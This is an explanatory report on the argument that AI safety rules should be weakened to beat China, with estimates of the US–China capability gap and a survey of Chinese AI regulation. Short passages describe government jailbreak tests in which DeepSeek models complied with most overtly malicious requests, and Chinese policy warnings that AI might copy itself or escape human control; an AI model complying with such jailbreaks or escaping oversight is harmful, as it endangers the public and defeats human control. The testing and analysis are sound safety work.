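# Race arguments against AI safety rules: what was claimed, what held up and what policymakers did

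## What the race argument claims and how it can be tested

A race argument against an AI safety rule is the claim that a government or company should reject or weaken the rule because the rule would help a rival. Company executives, investors and officials, most of them American, have made this argument since about 2017, and the rival they name is usually China. They have used it against many kinds of constraint, meaning any specific limit on developing, releasing, selling or using AI, whether set by law, government order or a company's own policy.

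On January 27, 2025, David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, made the race argument in a post about R1, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek had just released. R1 was about as capable as OpenAI's o1. A week earlier, President Trump had revoked an executive order by Joe Biden that required developers of the largest AI models to report their safety tests to the government. Sacks wrote that R1 proved Trump right. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes him as saying that Biden's order "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same." Sacks added "Obviously not" in brackets.

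### Five claims in one

The post is only a few lines long, but the full argument has five parts, and each can be true while another is false:

1. The rival is close.
2. The constraint slows the leader by an amount that matters.
3. The rival will not accept a constraint of its own, or slow down too.
4. Being overtaken would be worse than the harm the constraint prevents.
5. No milder version of the constraint would do.

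Sacks claimed that China was close, that the order held American companies back and that China would not restrict itself. In the post, he did not discuss how bad losing would be or whether a lighter order would have been enough.

The closeness of the race is the easiest part of the argument to check. It is usually measured by the lead, or gap, which is the number of months before the follower's best model matches what the leader's best model could do. The comparison is between frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. Recent estimates put China from some months to about two years behind.

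How much a constraint slows the leader depends on what it requires. Publishing a safety policy takes little time, but testing a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before release (pre-release evaluation) can take longer. In the United States, the federal body that tests models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025.

Americans often judge whether the rival will hold back without examining what its government has done. Abiri points out that China has had binding rules on generative AI since July 2023, so the answer "Obviously not" was wrong about regulation in general, though much of China's regulation controls political content.

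People who make the race argument seldom discuss milder rules, though someone has usually proposed them. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of the Senate's AI hearings of 2023 and 2024, identifies "AI nationalism" as an assumption running through the hearings. One of its examples is IBM's Christina Montgomery, who asked senators for "precision regulation", meaning rules for particular uses of AI but not for the technology itself. OpenAI and Google have proposed another alternative, preemption, in which a federal measure overrides or blocks state laws on the same subject. Either proposal could be a milder constraint or no constraint at all, depending on what the remaining rules require.

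### The case for the argument

Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies, published perhaps the best-known version of the race argument in June 2023 as *AI Will Save the World*. He wrote that the "single greatest risk of AI is that China wins global AI dominance" and the West does not (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2023). In his view, China's leaders regard AI as a tool for controlling their population and intend to spread that model abroad. He also dismisses the fear that AI might turn on people, arguing that a machine has no goals and wants nothing. This dismissal matters to the argument because, if the harm that a safety rule prevents is imaginary, almost any chance of Chinese dominance outweighs it.

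Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, emphasized China's freedom to act, telling an interviewer, "Trust me, China is not busy stopping things because of regulation." Navigating AI Risks' *Regulate or Compete?* quotes the remark at second hand. Schmidt advised waiting until something bad happened and working out the rules then.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a case that is harder to dismiss because it accepts that AI is dangerous. Aschenbrenner expects AI to take over AI research and rapidly improve itself until it reaches superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. "Every month of lead will matter for safety too," Aschenbrenner wrote in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner argued that two evenly matched sides would each drop their precautions for fear of the other,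 while a side with a comfortable lead could "cash in" part of it to stop and check its work.

In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) call the wider family of views the "dominance doctrine". It holds that once AI systems do most of the research, progress compounds, so whoever gets there first keeps pulling further ahead. The leader can then turn better AI into better weapons and disarm its opponents with little loss to itself. On these premises, even a small lead at the critical moment becomes permanent, and falling behind is a catastrophe. The doctrine also assumes that the winner can control the AI it has built.

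Taken literally, Aschenbrenner's argument is against constraints that come too early or add too little safety for the months they take, not against constraints as such. A lead held in reserve for safety helps only if someone eventually uses that time, and a mandatory review is one way to use it.

The same fear can also support a constraint. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, warned in a 2026 paper of a future in which authoritarian governments shape the rules for AI and the best models enable "automated repression at scale." It was concerned that American compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI, would help China catch up. That is the reasoning behind export controls on AI chips and the machines that make them, which require a government licence to sell these goods abroad.

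### What a constraint costs in months

Suppose, for illustration, that the leader is 7 months ahead and a new rule requires a 3-month review of each finished frontier model before release. A model that would have come out in month 0 comes out in month 3. The rival still matches it in month 7, so the lead at release falls from 7 months to 4.

Meanwhile the leader's researchers have kept working, and they finish the next model in month 6. They release it in month 9 and the rival matches it in month 13, so the lead is again 4 months. The review shortens the lead by 3 months in total, however many models go through it. Counted from when the leader finishes a model, rather than when it releases it, the lead is still 7 months.

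All of this depends on development continuing during the review. If the leader stops work during each review and needs 6 months to build each new model, it releases the second model in month 12, one month before the rival reaches that level, and the third in month 21, two months after the rival does.

A rule that slows development itself has a different effect. Slow the leader by 10% for 24 months and it makes 21.6 months' worth of progress, a loss of 2.4 months. The lead shrinks to 4.6. But this treats the rival as if it moved entirely under its own power, and followers learn a good deal from leaders: from published research, from leaks, from staff who change employers, and from open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. If half of the rival's progress comes from copying the leader, that half slows by 10% too. The rival then makes 22.8 months' worth of progress,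 and the cost to the leader falls to 1.2 months. In general:

months lost = slowdown × duration × (1 − share of the rival's progress that is copied)

By this formula, a rule would have to slow the leader by 29% to eliminate the 7-month lead within two years, or by 58% if the rival copied half of the leader's progress.

The result depends mainly on the size of the slowdown and the share copied, and nobody knows either very precisely. The calculation also assumes that the rival does not speed up in response and that every month of lead is worth the same. Aschenbrenner would reject the last assumption. If AI research is about to be automated, losing 1.2 months at that point could matter more than losing much more time years earlier.

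Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* gives a rough estimate of the slowdown from safety rules. The post, whose author sides with the AI safety movement, considers recent state bills that require large developers to disclose safety policies and test for catastrophic abilities. Testing might cost a company $25 million, at most a thousandth of the $25 billion to $75 billion needed to train a next-generation model. People at AI laboratories put the full cost, including staff and delay, nearer 1%. If the next round of demands added another 1%, an American advantage of ten times China's compute would shrink to about 9.8 times. The post equates the tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years, and by that conversion, losing 2% of compute would shorten the lead by less than a week.

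These are guesses, some from unnamed insiders, and they do not cover a rule that delays finished models for months. The author also concedes that rules on the users of AI could do harm that would not show up in a compute budget. The author's example is Colorado's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination, which could discourage schools, hospitals and small firms from adopting AI.

### The academic criticism and the replies to it

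Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls the policy of giving up oversight for speed the "Regulation Sacrifice". Abiri argues that the policy makes sense only if a brief speedup without regulation produces a lasting lead, if rules cause enough delay to matter, and if reaching the frontier first adds more security than hasty release removes. Abiri finds all three assumptions false.

The case against a lasting lead rests on how fast Chinese models have caught up. On one public ranking, they went from 9.3% behind to 1.7% behind in thirteen months. Abiri concludes that countries are accepting permanent risks in return for a temporary benefit. But a defender of the race argument can use the same evidence, because even a short delay could let such a close rival take first place. The disagreement is therefore about how much a short lead is worth. Abiri allows that accepting the risks might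 be rational if a year of superiority brought decisive strategic benefits, and Aschenbrenner expects that it would.

Abiri's evidence on delay comes mostly from other industries. A British scheme that let financial firms test products under supervision cut authorisation times by 40%. A meta-analysis of 58 studies found that environmental rules tend to stimulate innovation. The US drug regulator's median review time fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed and funded the process. These analogies are limited, and the drug example supports the opposite view, because a 9.9-month wait would use up the whole 7-month lead in the example above. Abiri also acknowledges that bad rules are expensive, citing the Dodd-Frank Act, which raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year and hit small banks hardest. The evidence supports the narrower point that the burden of oversight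 depends heavily on its design, which weakens any claim that no milder version would do. It is much weaker evidence on whether a given AI rule would slow a given company.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, questions whether the race exists in the form its promoters describe. His essay *The Most Dangerous Fiction* concludes that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence and lasting dominance was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). The danger is that the story could become self-fulfilling, because China may start to race if it believes that America is racing. An earlier paper he co-wrote, *An AI race for strategic advantage* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2018), warned that talk of a race could encourage developers to cut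 corners on safety.

*When the Chips are Down* (2026), by Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, traces how technology companies used the story of an AI race. A companion article, Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, gives many of the details. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch." In its 2025 advice to the Trump administration, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and brought it into every proposal.

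This is good evidence about who promotes the argument and what they stand to gain, but weaker evidence about whether they are right. People with a stake in an argument can still be correct, and China could overtake American companies by building better models, without any plan for superintelligence. Transformer acknowledges that the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have declared that they are pursuing AGI. Critics have connections too. Transformer discloses that its main funder also financed think tanks that helped to shape the export controls. Ó hÉigeartaigh accepts, in a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, that AI may at some point let a leader hold its advantage indefinitely; the "fiction" is the claim that China is already racing for that advantage.

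Rendall and colleagues directly challenge Aschenbrenner's plan to use a lead in AI to improve safety. The plan assumes that the United States could reach superintelligence without provoking a Chinese attack, and that Washington would then want to use its advantage for safety. They see little sign that it would want to. They also quote a 2025 strategy paper by Dan Hendrycks, Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, which warns that a race could lead officials to "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" of AI rather than fall behind. Schmidt, as noted earlier, wanted to wait for something bad to happen. Wang had taken out a full-page newspaper advertisement that January telling Trump that America must win "the AI War".

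### Judging a particular case

To test one use of the argument, a researcher needs the speaker's exact words, their date, the constraint at issue, and the claim about relative capability that the words state or imply. Later measurements of the capability gap can show whether that claim was right, but not how much harm the constraint would have done, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the decision had gone the other way. Whether the speaker stood to profit does not determine whether the claim was accurate.

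The last part of the record is what decision-makers did and the reasons they gave. Those reasons are weak evidence of what caused a decision, because officials and lobbyists choose reasons that persuade. In *Marc Andreessen says his A.I. policy conversations in D.C. ‘go very differently’* (Mollman, 2023), Andreessen describes talking to the same Washington official twice, once about the technology industry and once about China, and calls the second "a completely different conversation." People who know this will mention China whatever their motive. Sacks's post, for example, cited DeepSeek's R1 as proof that Trump was right to revoke Biden's order, but R1 was released on the day of the revocation and so can hardly have prompted it.

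## How far China has been behind the United States in AI, 2017 to 2026

Since 2023 the best Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by 7 months on average, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities. The gap has ranged from 4 to 14 months, and every model at the frontier in that period was American. Other researchers get different numbers, in large part because they use different tests and methods, and some publish percentages that make the gap look tiny.

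### How researchers estimate the gap

The simplest method is to take a benchmark (a standard set of test questions or tasks) and count the months between the first American model to reach a given score and the first Chinese one. Benchmarks become less useful once the leading models answer nearly every question correctly, because a better model can't score much higher and the gap seems to vanish.

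Epoch AI compares models using its Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) describes the method. A statistical model assigns a capability to every AI model and a difficulty to every benchmark, adjusting both to fit the known results, so researchers can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. By Epoch AI's figures, the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem step by step before answering). At that pace, a 7-point gap equals about six months of progress.

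Stanford University's AI Index, an annual report, gives the gap as a percentage instead, and is the source of the fall from 9.3% to 1.7% that Abiri cites. The figures come from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote for the better of two anonymous answers and each model gets a rating like a chess player's. Leading models were rated around 1,400 in early 2025, so a 1.7% gap was about 24 points, and voters would have preferred the American model in roughly 53 of 100 comparisons. The models were close, but the percentage means little because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would reduce the gap to 1% without changing any votes.

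All these methods miss unreleased models. OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 and released it in April 2025. When DeepSeek's R1 came out in January 2025, the public rankings compared it with the older o1, although OpenAI already had the considerably stronger o3. The indexes also concentrate on language models, and China does better in some other fields, such as video generation.

### The years before 2023

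No comparable series covers 2017 to 2022. People cited counts of research papers, Chinese companies' success in face recognition, and the size of China's population and data, none of which measures how capable a general-purpose model is.

The best single comparison is probably GLM-130B, a language model that Tsinghua University and the company Zhipu released in August 2022. Its developers reported that it slightly outperformed GPT-3, an OpenAI model from May 2020, on English-language tests. Their scores imply a lag of about 26 months.

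### What DeepSeek's V3 and R1 showed

DeepSeek released V3 in late December 2024 and R1 on January 20, 2025. V3 answers directly, while R1 reasons before it answers. DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many maths and programming problems and an automatic check rewards correct answers. OpenAI had introduced reasoning models four months before R1 without explaining how it trained them, whereas DeepSeek published both its method and the model's weights.

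Epoch AI estimates that training V3 took 3.4 × 10²⁴ operations, about a sixth of its estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. An updated V3 from March 2025 scores 136.5 on Epoch's index, against 125.8 for GPT-4. This was impressive, but all developers were getting more efficient in those two years, as Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, pointed out in a January 2025 essay. He judged V3 to be close to American models 7 to 10 months older. Amodei was arguing for tighter chip controls at the time, which gave him a reason to play V3 down, but his estimate agrees well with Epoch's average.

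Newspapers repeated a cost of about $5.6 million. DeepSeek's technical report calculates it from 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The figure covers the final training run of V3 and, as the report states, excludes earlier research and trial runs. It also excludes salaries, data, the price of the chips and the step that turned V3 into R1, for which DeepSeek later gave a figure of $294,000. The $5.6 million figure was accurate for V3's final run, but comparing it with an American company's whole budget was a mistake. Amodei put the cost of training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's best models of 2024, at a few tens of millions of dollars, which is a fairer comparison and shows a much smaller gap.

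R1 scores 139.3 on Epoch's index, between OpenAI's o1-mini of September 2024 (136.6) and the full o1 of December 2024 (142.7). That puts R1 between one and four months behind released American models. It was the closest a Chinese company had come to matching American companies in the most important new technique of the time.

A year later, DeepSeek's lag had grown to about eight months. Its V3.2, released on December 1, 2025, scores 144.6, about the same as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from March 2025. The margin of error includes the scores of both o1 and o3, so the lag could be anywhere from seven and a half to eleven and a half months. Other Chinese companies were doing no better by then. Alibaba's Qwen3 had reached 145.3 in July 2025, only four months after Gemini 2.5 Pro, but no Chinese model in Epoch's data scored appreciably higher in the rest of the year, while the top American score rose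 to 154.

### The US government's tests

CAISI, the federal testing body, published its first comparison in September 2025. It tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some of them private. In software engineering and cybersecurity, the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model, V3.1. CAISI also found DeepSeek's models much easier to misuse. The most secure of them complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to defeat a model's safeguards), compared with 8% for the American models.

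Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, said the report showed DeepSeek "trailing far behind." The scores support this only on some tests. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 73.5% and DeepSeek's V3.1 scored 40%. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, they scored 89.8% and 89%. CAISI later published these scores beside its results for Kimi K2 Thinking, a model that the Beijing company Moonshot released in November 2025. Kimi K2 Thinking was only a modest improvement on V3.1, though it scored slightly higher than GPT-5 on one set of competition mathematics problems.

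In its next evaluation, CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 on nine benchmarks in five fields and estimated that it was about 8 months behind the leading US models, at roughly the level of GPT-5. The method resembles Epoch's and comes from school testing. It assumes that a model's chance of solving a task depends only on the model's capability minus the task's difficulty, and CAISI estimates both from which tasks each model solves. On the resulting scale, every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

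The individual results show how much depends on the choice of test:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, not public) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| PortBench (rewriting software, not public) | 78% | 60% | 44% |

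V4 Pro comes close on the familiar public tests but falls well short on the two whose questions developers could not have seen in advance. This may be because DeepSeek, deliberately or not, tuned its model to well-known tests, or because the private tests happen to require skills that Chinese developers have neglected. DeepSeek's own figures, from benchmarks it chose, imply a lag of about 2 months, so a buyer or official who relied on them would have thought the gap was a quarter of the size that CAISI found.

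CAISI's choices also need checking, because it belongs to a government that wants American models to win. It chose its benchmarks before seeing results and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores, which rules out the crudest kinds of bias. But it weights the five fields equally and tested abstract reasoning only with ARC-AGI-2, so that one benchmark accounted for a fifth of V4 Pro's result.

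CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, from the company formerly called Zhipu, matched GPT-5.2 in overall ability and Claude Opus 4.6 in hacking. GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026, six months after GPT-5.2 and four months after Opus 4.6. Its developer had placed it between the newer Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. On PortBench it scored 42%, against 61% for Opus 4.8. The estimated gap was 8 months for V4 Pro and 6 for GLM-5.2, but part of the change may come from the tests, because the later evaluation did not test abstract reasoning, where V4 Pro had done badly.

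In July CAISI and its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute, tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 only on hacking. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) gave it 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and it never gained full control. The strongest American models did so for 20 of the 41 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading models. K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, and it beat GLM-5.2 throughout. The testers called these results preliminary and did not convert them into a lag in months.

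### Two opposite trends in late 2026

K3 had looked nearly equal to the top American models on Moonshot's own benchmarks. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that it beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks and Anthropic's stronger Claude Fable 5 on 12. This time an independent ranking partly supported Moonshot's results. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, ranked K3 third in the world in July. By mid-September K3 had fallen to ninth because American companies had released newer models, according to *As the world debates the risks of AI* (ABC News, 2026).

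By early December, Artificial Analysis's top ten included no Chinese models. The Chinese AI entrepreneur Qi Ruifeng (祁, 2026) writes in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?") that the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, ranked twelfth with 47 points, against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The same Kimi model had ranked fourth before Artificial Analysis switched to harder and less public tests in October. Qi thinks the new tests are better because they include long software and research tasks, which companies now want models to do.

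Measured in percentages, the gap moved the other way. Bloomberg's research arm put it at 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October the state newspaper China Daily reported a gap of around 3% in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). Two months later, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 28% below the leader. Good models all score near the top of easier tests and spread out on harder ones, so the rise from 3% to 28% does not mean China fell that much further behind in two months.

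Estimates in months have less of this problem, but they also disagree. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gave a range of 3 to 12 months in a 2026 report that Huxiu published in Chinese as *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026). Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026. Chinese companies make most of the leading open-weight models, so this can be compared with CAISI's estimate for the same period, which is longer, at 6 to 8 months. CAISI's heavier use of private tests could explain some of the difference. In late November, Ahmed (2026) put the lag at up to nine months in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

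### Copying from American models

Some of China's progress comes from distillation, a standard technique of training one model on another's answers. DeepSeek used it openly when it trained a small Alibaba model on R1's output and released the result alongside R1. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission.

In February 2026 Anthropic said that groups connected with the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic reported a larger campaign in September. Qi notes that these are Anthropic's own findings, that the Chinese companies have not confirmed the details, and that nobody can tell how much the copied answers improved their models.

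Distillation makes a measured gap hard to interpret. A Chinese model that is 6 months behind may reflect what Chinese developers can do alone or how quickly they can copy American work. If copying matters a great deal, a constraint on American companies reduces their lead less, and they could lengthen that lead by guarding their models better, as OpenAI and Anthropic have been trying to do.

### Predictions about who is ahead

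Eric Schmidt made the best-known forecast in November 2017, at a Washington conference on AI and security. He said China would catch up by 2020, be better than the United States by 2025 and dominate the AI industry by 2030. The 2020 forecast was wrong, at least for language models, because Chinese developers did not match GPT-3, released that year, until 2022. The 2025 forecast was also wrong. In May 2024 Schmidt overestimated the American lead, putting it at two or three years, although Epoch has never measured a gap above 14 months. By December 2024 he believed that China had caught up within the past six months. He was right that the gap had narrowed sharply, but China was still behind.

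Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who once ran Google's business in China, published *AI Superpowers* in 2018. In it he rated the two countries' relative strength in several kinds of AI and expected China to go from level with the United States to a 60–40 lead in internet applications within five years. That forecast is too vague to check because Lee did not define what the shares measured. His larger premise, that the big discoveries were over and success would now depend on applying them, was wrong because the technology behind ChatGPT was still to come. In March 2025 Lee told Reuters that China was about three months behind in some core technologies and ahead in some areas. His estimate was about right for R1 but too optimistic about China's position at the end of the year.

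Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told CNBC in January 2025 that DeepSeek's model was roughly on par with the best American ones. The claim held up for models the public could use, since DeepSeek's R1 was only slightly behind OpenAI's o1, but it was wrong if "the best" includes OpenAI's o3, which was not yet publicly available.

Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which wants to sell chips to China. In November 2025 he told the *Financial Times* that China was going to win the AI race, and within hours he issued a softer statement that China was "nanoseconds behind." He gave no date for the prediction and did not define winning, so it can't be tested. If the second remark meant that the two countries were level, it was wrong, because China was about eight months behind.

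David Sacks estimated in June 2025 that China was three to six months behind. His estimate holds up best of all, since DeepSeek's latest model at the time was just short of the December 2024 version of o1, and Alibaba narrowed the gap to four months in July. A small number was obviously useful to Sacks politically, but his was about right when he gave it, although it was out of date by Christmas.

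### How long a lead lasts

Developers can improve a model with more compute or with better algorithms, the methods used to train and run it. A lead in compute lasts as long as the rival cannot get the chips, but a lead in algorithms can disappear as soon as the rival learns the methods.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithms have contributed more in recent years. He has access to figures that outsiders have to guess. He reports that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and that public estimates have usually been too high.

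His article's comparison of GPT-4o and o1 shows how much a new training method can do. The two models were about equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training, which teaches that skill. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports that they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's version of the capability index. The difference comes largely from reinforcement learning and is bigger than a normal year's progress at the frontier. DeepSeek had its own version of the method four months after OpenAI's first reasoning models.

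A rough formula connects algorithms with the length of a lead. Suppose that both sides have equally good algorithms and the follower has less compute. It reaches the leader's present level once better algorithms have cut the compute required to what it owns:

lag in years = log(leader's compute ÷ follower's compute) ÷ log(yearly gain in efficiency)

Epoch AI finds that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, a leader with ten times as much compute would be 15 months ahead. An older estimate of a threefold yearly reduction gives a lead of 25 months. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) argues for a yearly reduction of 16 to 60 times, based on the most economical models of 2023 to 2025, which would shorten the lead to between 7 and 10 months. This last range is closest to the gap that Epoch and CAISI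 have measured, but the match may be a coincidence, because the true compute ratio is uncertain and followers do not get every new algorithm immediately.

By this reasoning, a lead of several months is normal and hard to extend by releasing models faster. An American company that skips a safety test can release its model a few weeks sooner, but its rivals can then learn from it that much sooner.

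There are two reasons to doubt that the past pattern will continue. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers need it to try out new algorithms, and China has much less of it. AI has also begun to speed up its own development. According to the Scripps News article *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), the testing organisation METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR thinks the main cause is probably Anthropic's own use of AI.

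Suppose that an American leader starts 7 months ahead and doubles its pace while a Chinese follower continues at the old pace. After a year, the follower has reached the level the leader passed 2.5 months into that year, so the lag has grown to 9.5 months. After two years, the lag is 15.5 months. It grows less, or not at all, if the follower also speeds up or copies most of what it needs. Qi expects American companies to benefit first but finds too little evidence so far of a lasting difference in speed.

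### The estimates by date

The entries marked "from Epoch AI's scores" compare a Chinese model's release date with the release dates of the American models with the closest scores on the index.

| Date | How far behind | Source |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | About 26 months (GLM-130B) | Developers' own scores |
| 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
| January 2025 | 1 to 4 months (DeepSeek R1) | From Epoch AI's scores |
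| July 2025 | 4 months (Alibaba's Qwen3) | From Epoch AI's scores |
| December 2025 | About 8 months (DeepSeek V3.2) | From Epoch AI's scores |
| April 2026 | About 8 months (DeepSeek V4 Pro) | CAISI |
| June 2026 | About 6 months overall, 4 in hacking (GLM-5.2) | CAISI |
| November 2026 | Up to 9 months | Ahmed |

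## What rules and aims China has had for AI

In May 2023 many people in the American technology industry saw China's stricter AI rules as an American advantage because they thought regulation slowed development, according to Axios' *China races ahead of U.S. on AI regulation* (2023). By January 2025 David Sacks was defending the repeal of an American rule on the opposite premise, that China would "obviously not" restrict its own companies. By then China had been adding binding AI rules for about three years.

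### The binding rules

China has no general AI law. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* describes a series of regulations instead, each for a different kind of AI product. A 2021 privacy law also applies.

| Rule | In force | What a company must do | Main aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal Information Protection Law | November 2021 | Have consent or another legal ground for using personal data; keep automated decisions fair and explain important ones | Privacy |
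| Recommendation-algorithm rules | March 2022 | Register algorithms that could sway public opinion; let users switch off personalised recommendations | Control of online opinion, consumer protection |
| Deep-synthesis rules (deepfakes) | January 2023 | Verify users' identities; label realistic fakes; tell users to get consent from people whose face or voice they edit | Fraud, disinformation, political control |
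| Interim measures on generative AI | August 2023 | Pass a security assessment and register before offering the public a service that could sway opinion | Political content control, with some privacy and discrimination rules |
| Labelling rules | September 2025 | Put a visible label on AI-generated content and a hidden one in the file | Deception |
| Ethics review measures | Issued March 2026 | Set up an ethics committee; submit some high-risk work to outside experts | Harm to health, emotions and behaviour |
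| Rules on human-like AI | July 2026 | Assess safety and report to regulators before launch, and again at 1 million registered or 100,000 monthly users | Emotional dependence, protection of minors |

The 2023 measures matter most for the race argument because they can delay a release. Regulators dropped some of the most daunting requirements after companies objected, according to the Taipei Times (2024). For example, the first draft would have made developers guarantee that their training data was accurate, while the final version only calls for steps to improve it.

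A technical standard from February 2024 describes the assessment. The company writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. A second set contains questions the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95% of them. The model must also answer at least 95% of a third set, which includes questions about China's political system and history, so a developer can't pass by building a chatbot that avoids politics altogether.

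The first group of risks is content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state. The others include discrimination, invasion of privacy and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. The list includes no test of whether a model could copy itself to another computer or help someone make a biological weapon.

These controls seem to have reduced Chinese models' general ability only slightly. ChinaTalk's *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots* found that the best ones trailed close behind ChatGPT on questions that did not trigger censorship. The controls did delay public releases, at least at first. Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie in March 2023 and opened it to the general public on August 31, after regulators approved it. Part of that five-month wait came before the measures took effect, so it overstates the delay an assessment normally causes. Baidu could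 also keep improving its models in the meantime, because the measures cover services for the public in mainland China and do not apply to research or internal use.

### Catastrophic risk in Chinese policy

Chinese officials have written about losing control of AI since September 2024, mostly in non-binding documents. That month a framework warned that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. It was issued under the guidance of the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. A 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) traces how the concern then spread. In May 2026 regulators issued guidelines telling developers of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) to get better at detecting, blocking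 and recovering from improper behaviour. In July President Xi Jinping said that AI should "always remain under human control."

Other measures from 2026 are harder to classify. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Richard Chen, 2026) describes a state-led project to build a safety benchmark for large models that deals with data leaks and false answers. Regulators also considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, according to a Reuters report cited in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. Such restrictions would constrain companies that have won users abroad by giving their models away, but they could serve national security or commercial secrecy as easily as safety.

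The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, calls the rules on human-like AI a "significant expansion" of Chinese regulation beyond censorship. But the harms these rules address are social, such as a teenager's attachment to a chatbot.

China has mainly enforced the AI rules that are easiest to check. Enforcement intensified in 2026, mostly over labelling, according to China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026). *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the regulator sanctioned the video editor Jianying and the image generator Jimeng AI for labelling violations. Anyone can see a missing label, but a dangerous ability may appear only in tests that the rules do not require. CAISI's jailbreak tests of DeepSeek's models suggest that a company can operate under the Chinese rules with very weak protection against misuse.

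### Whether China is racing to AGI

The journalist Derek Thompson often hears people who say they are not experts on China argue that America can't slow down on AI because China won't. For *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) asked a dozen China experts about this claim. They disagree with one another, partly because the Chinese government and Chinese companies seem to want different things.

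Chinese government plans contain very little about AGI. The State Council's 2017 plan, which set the goal of world leadership in AI by 2030 and alarmed Washington, mentions it once in passing, in a line about mathematical theory quoted in Kyle Chan's newsletter High Capacity. In April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, the Communist Party's Politburo called for attention to AGI and for precautions against its risks.

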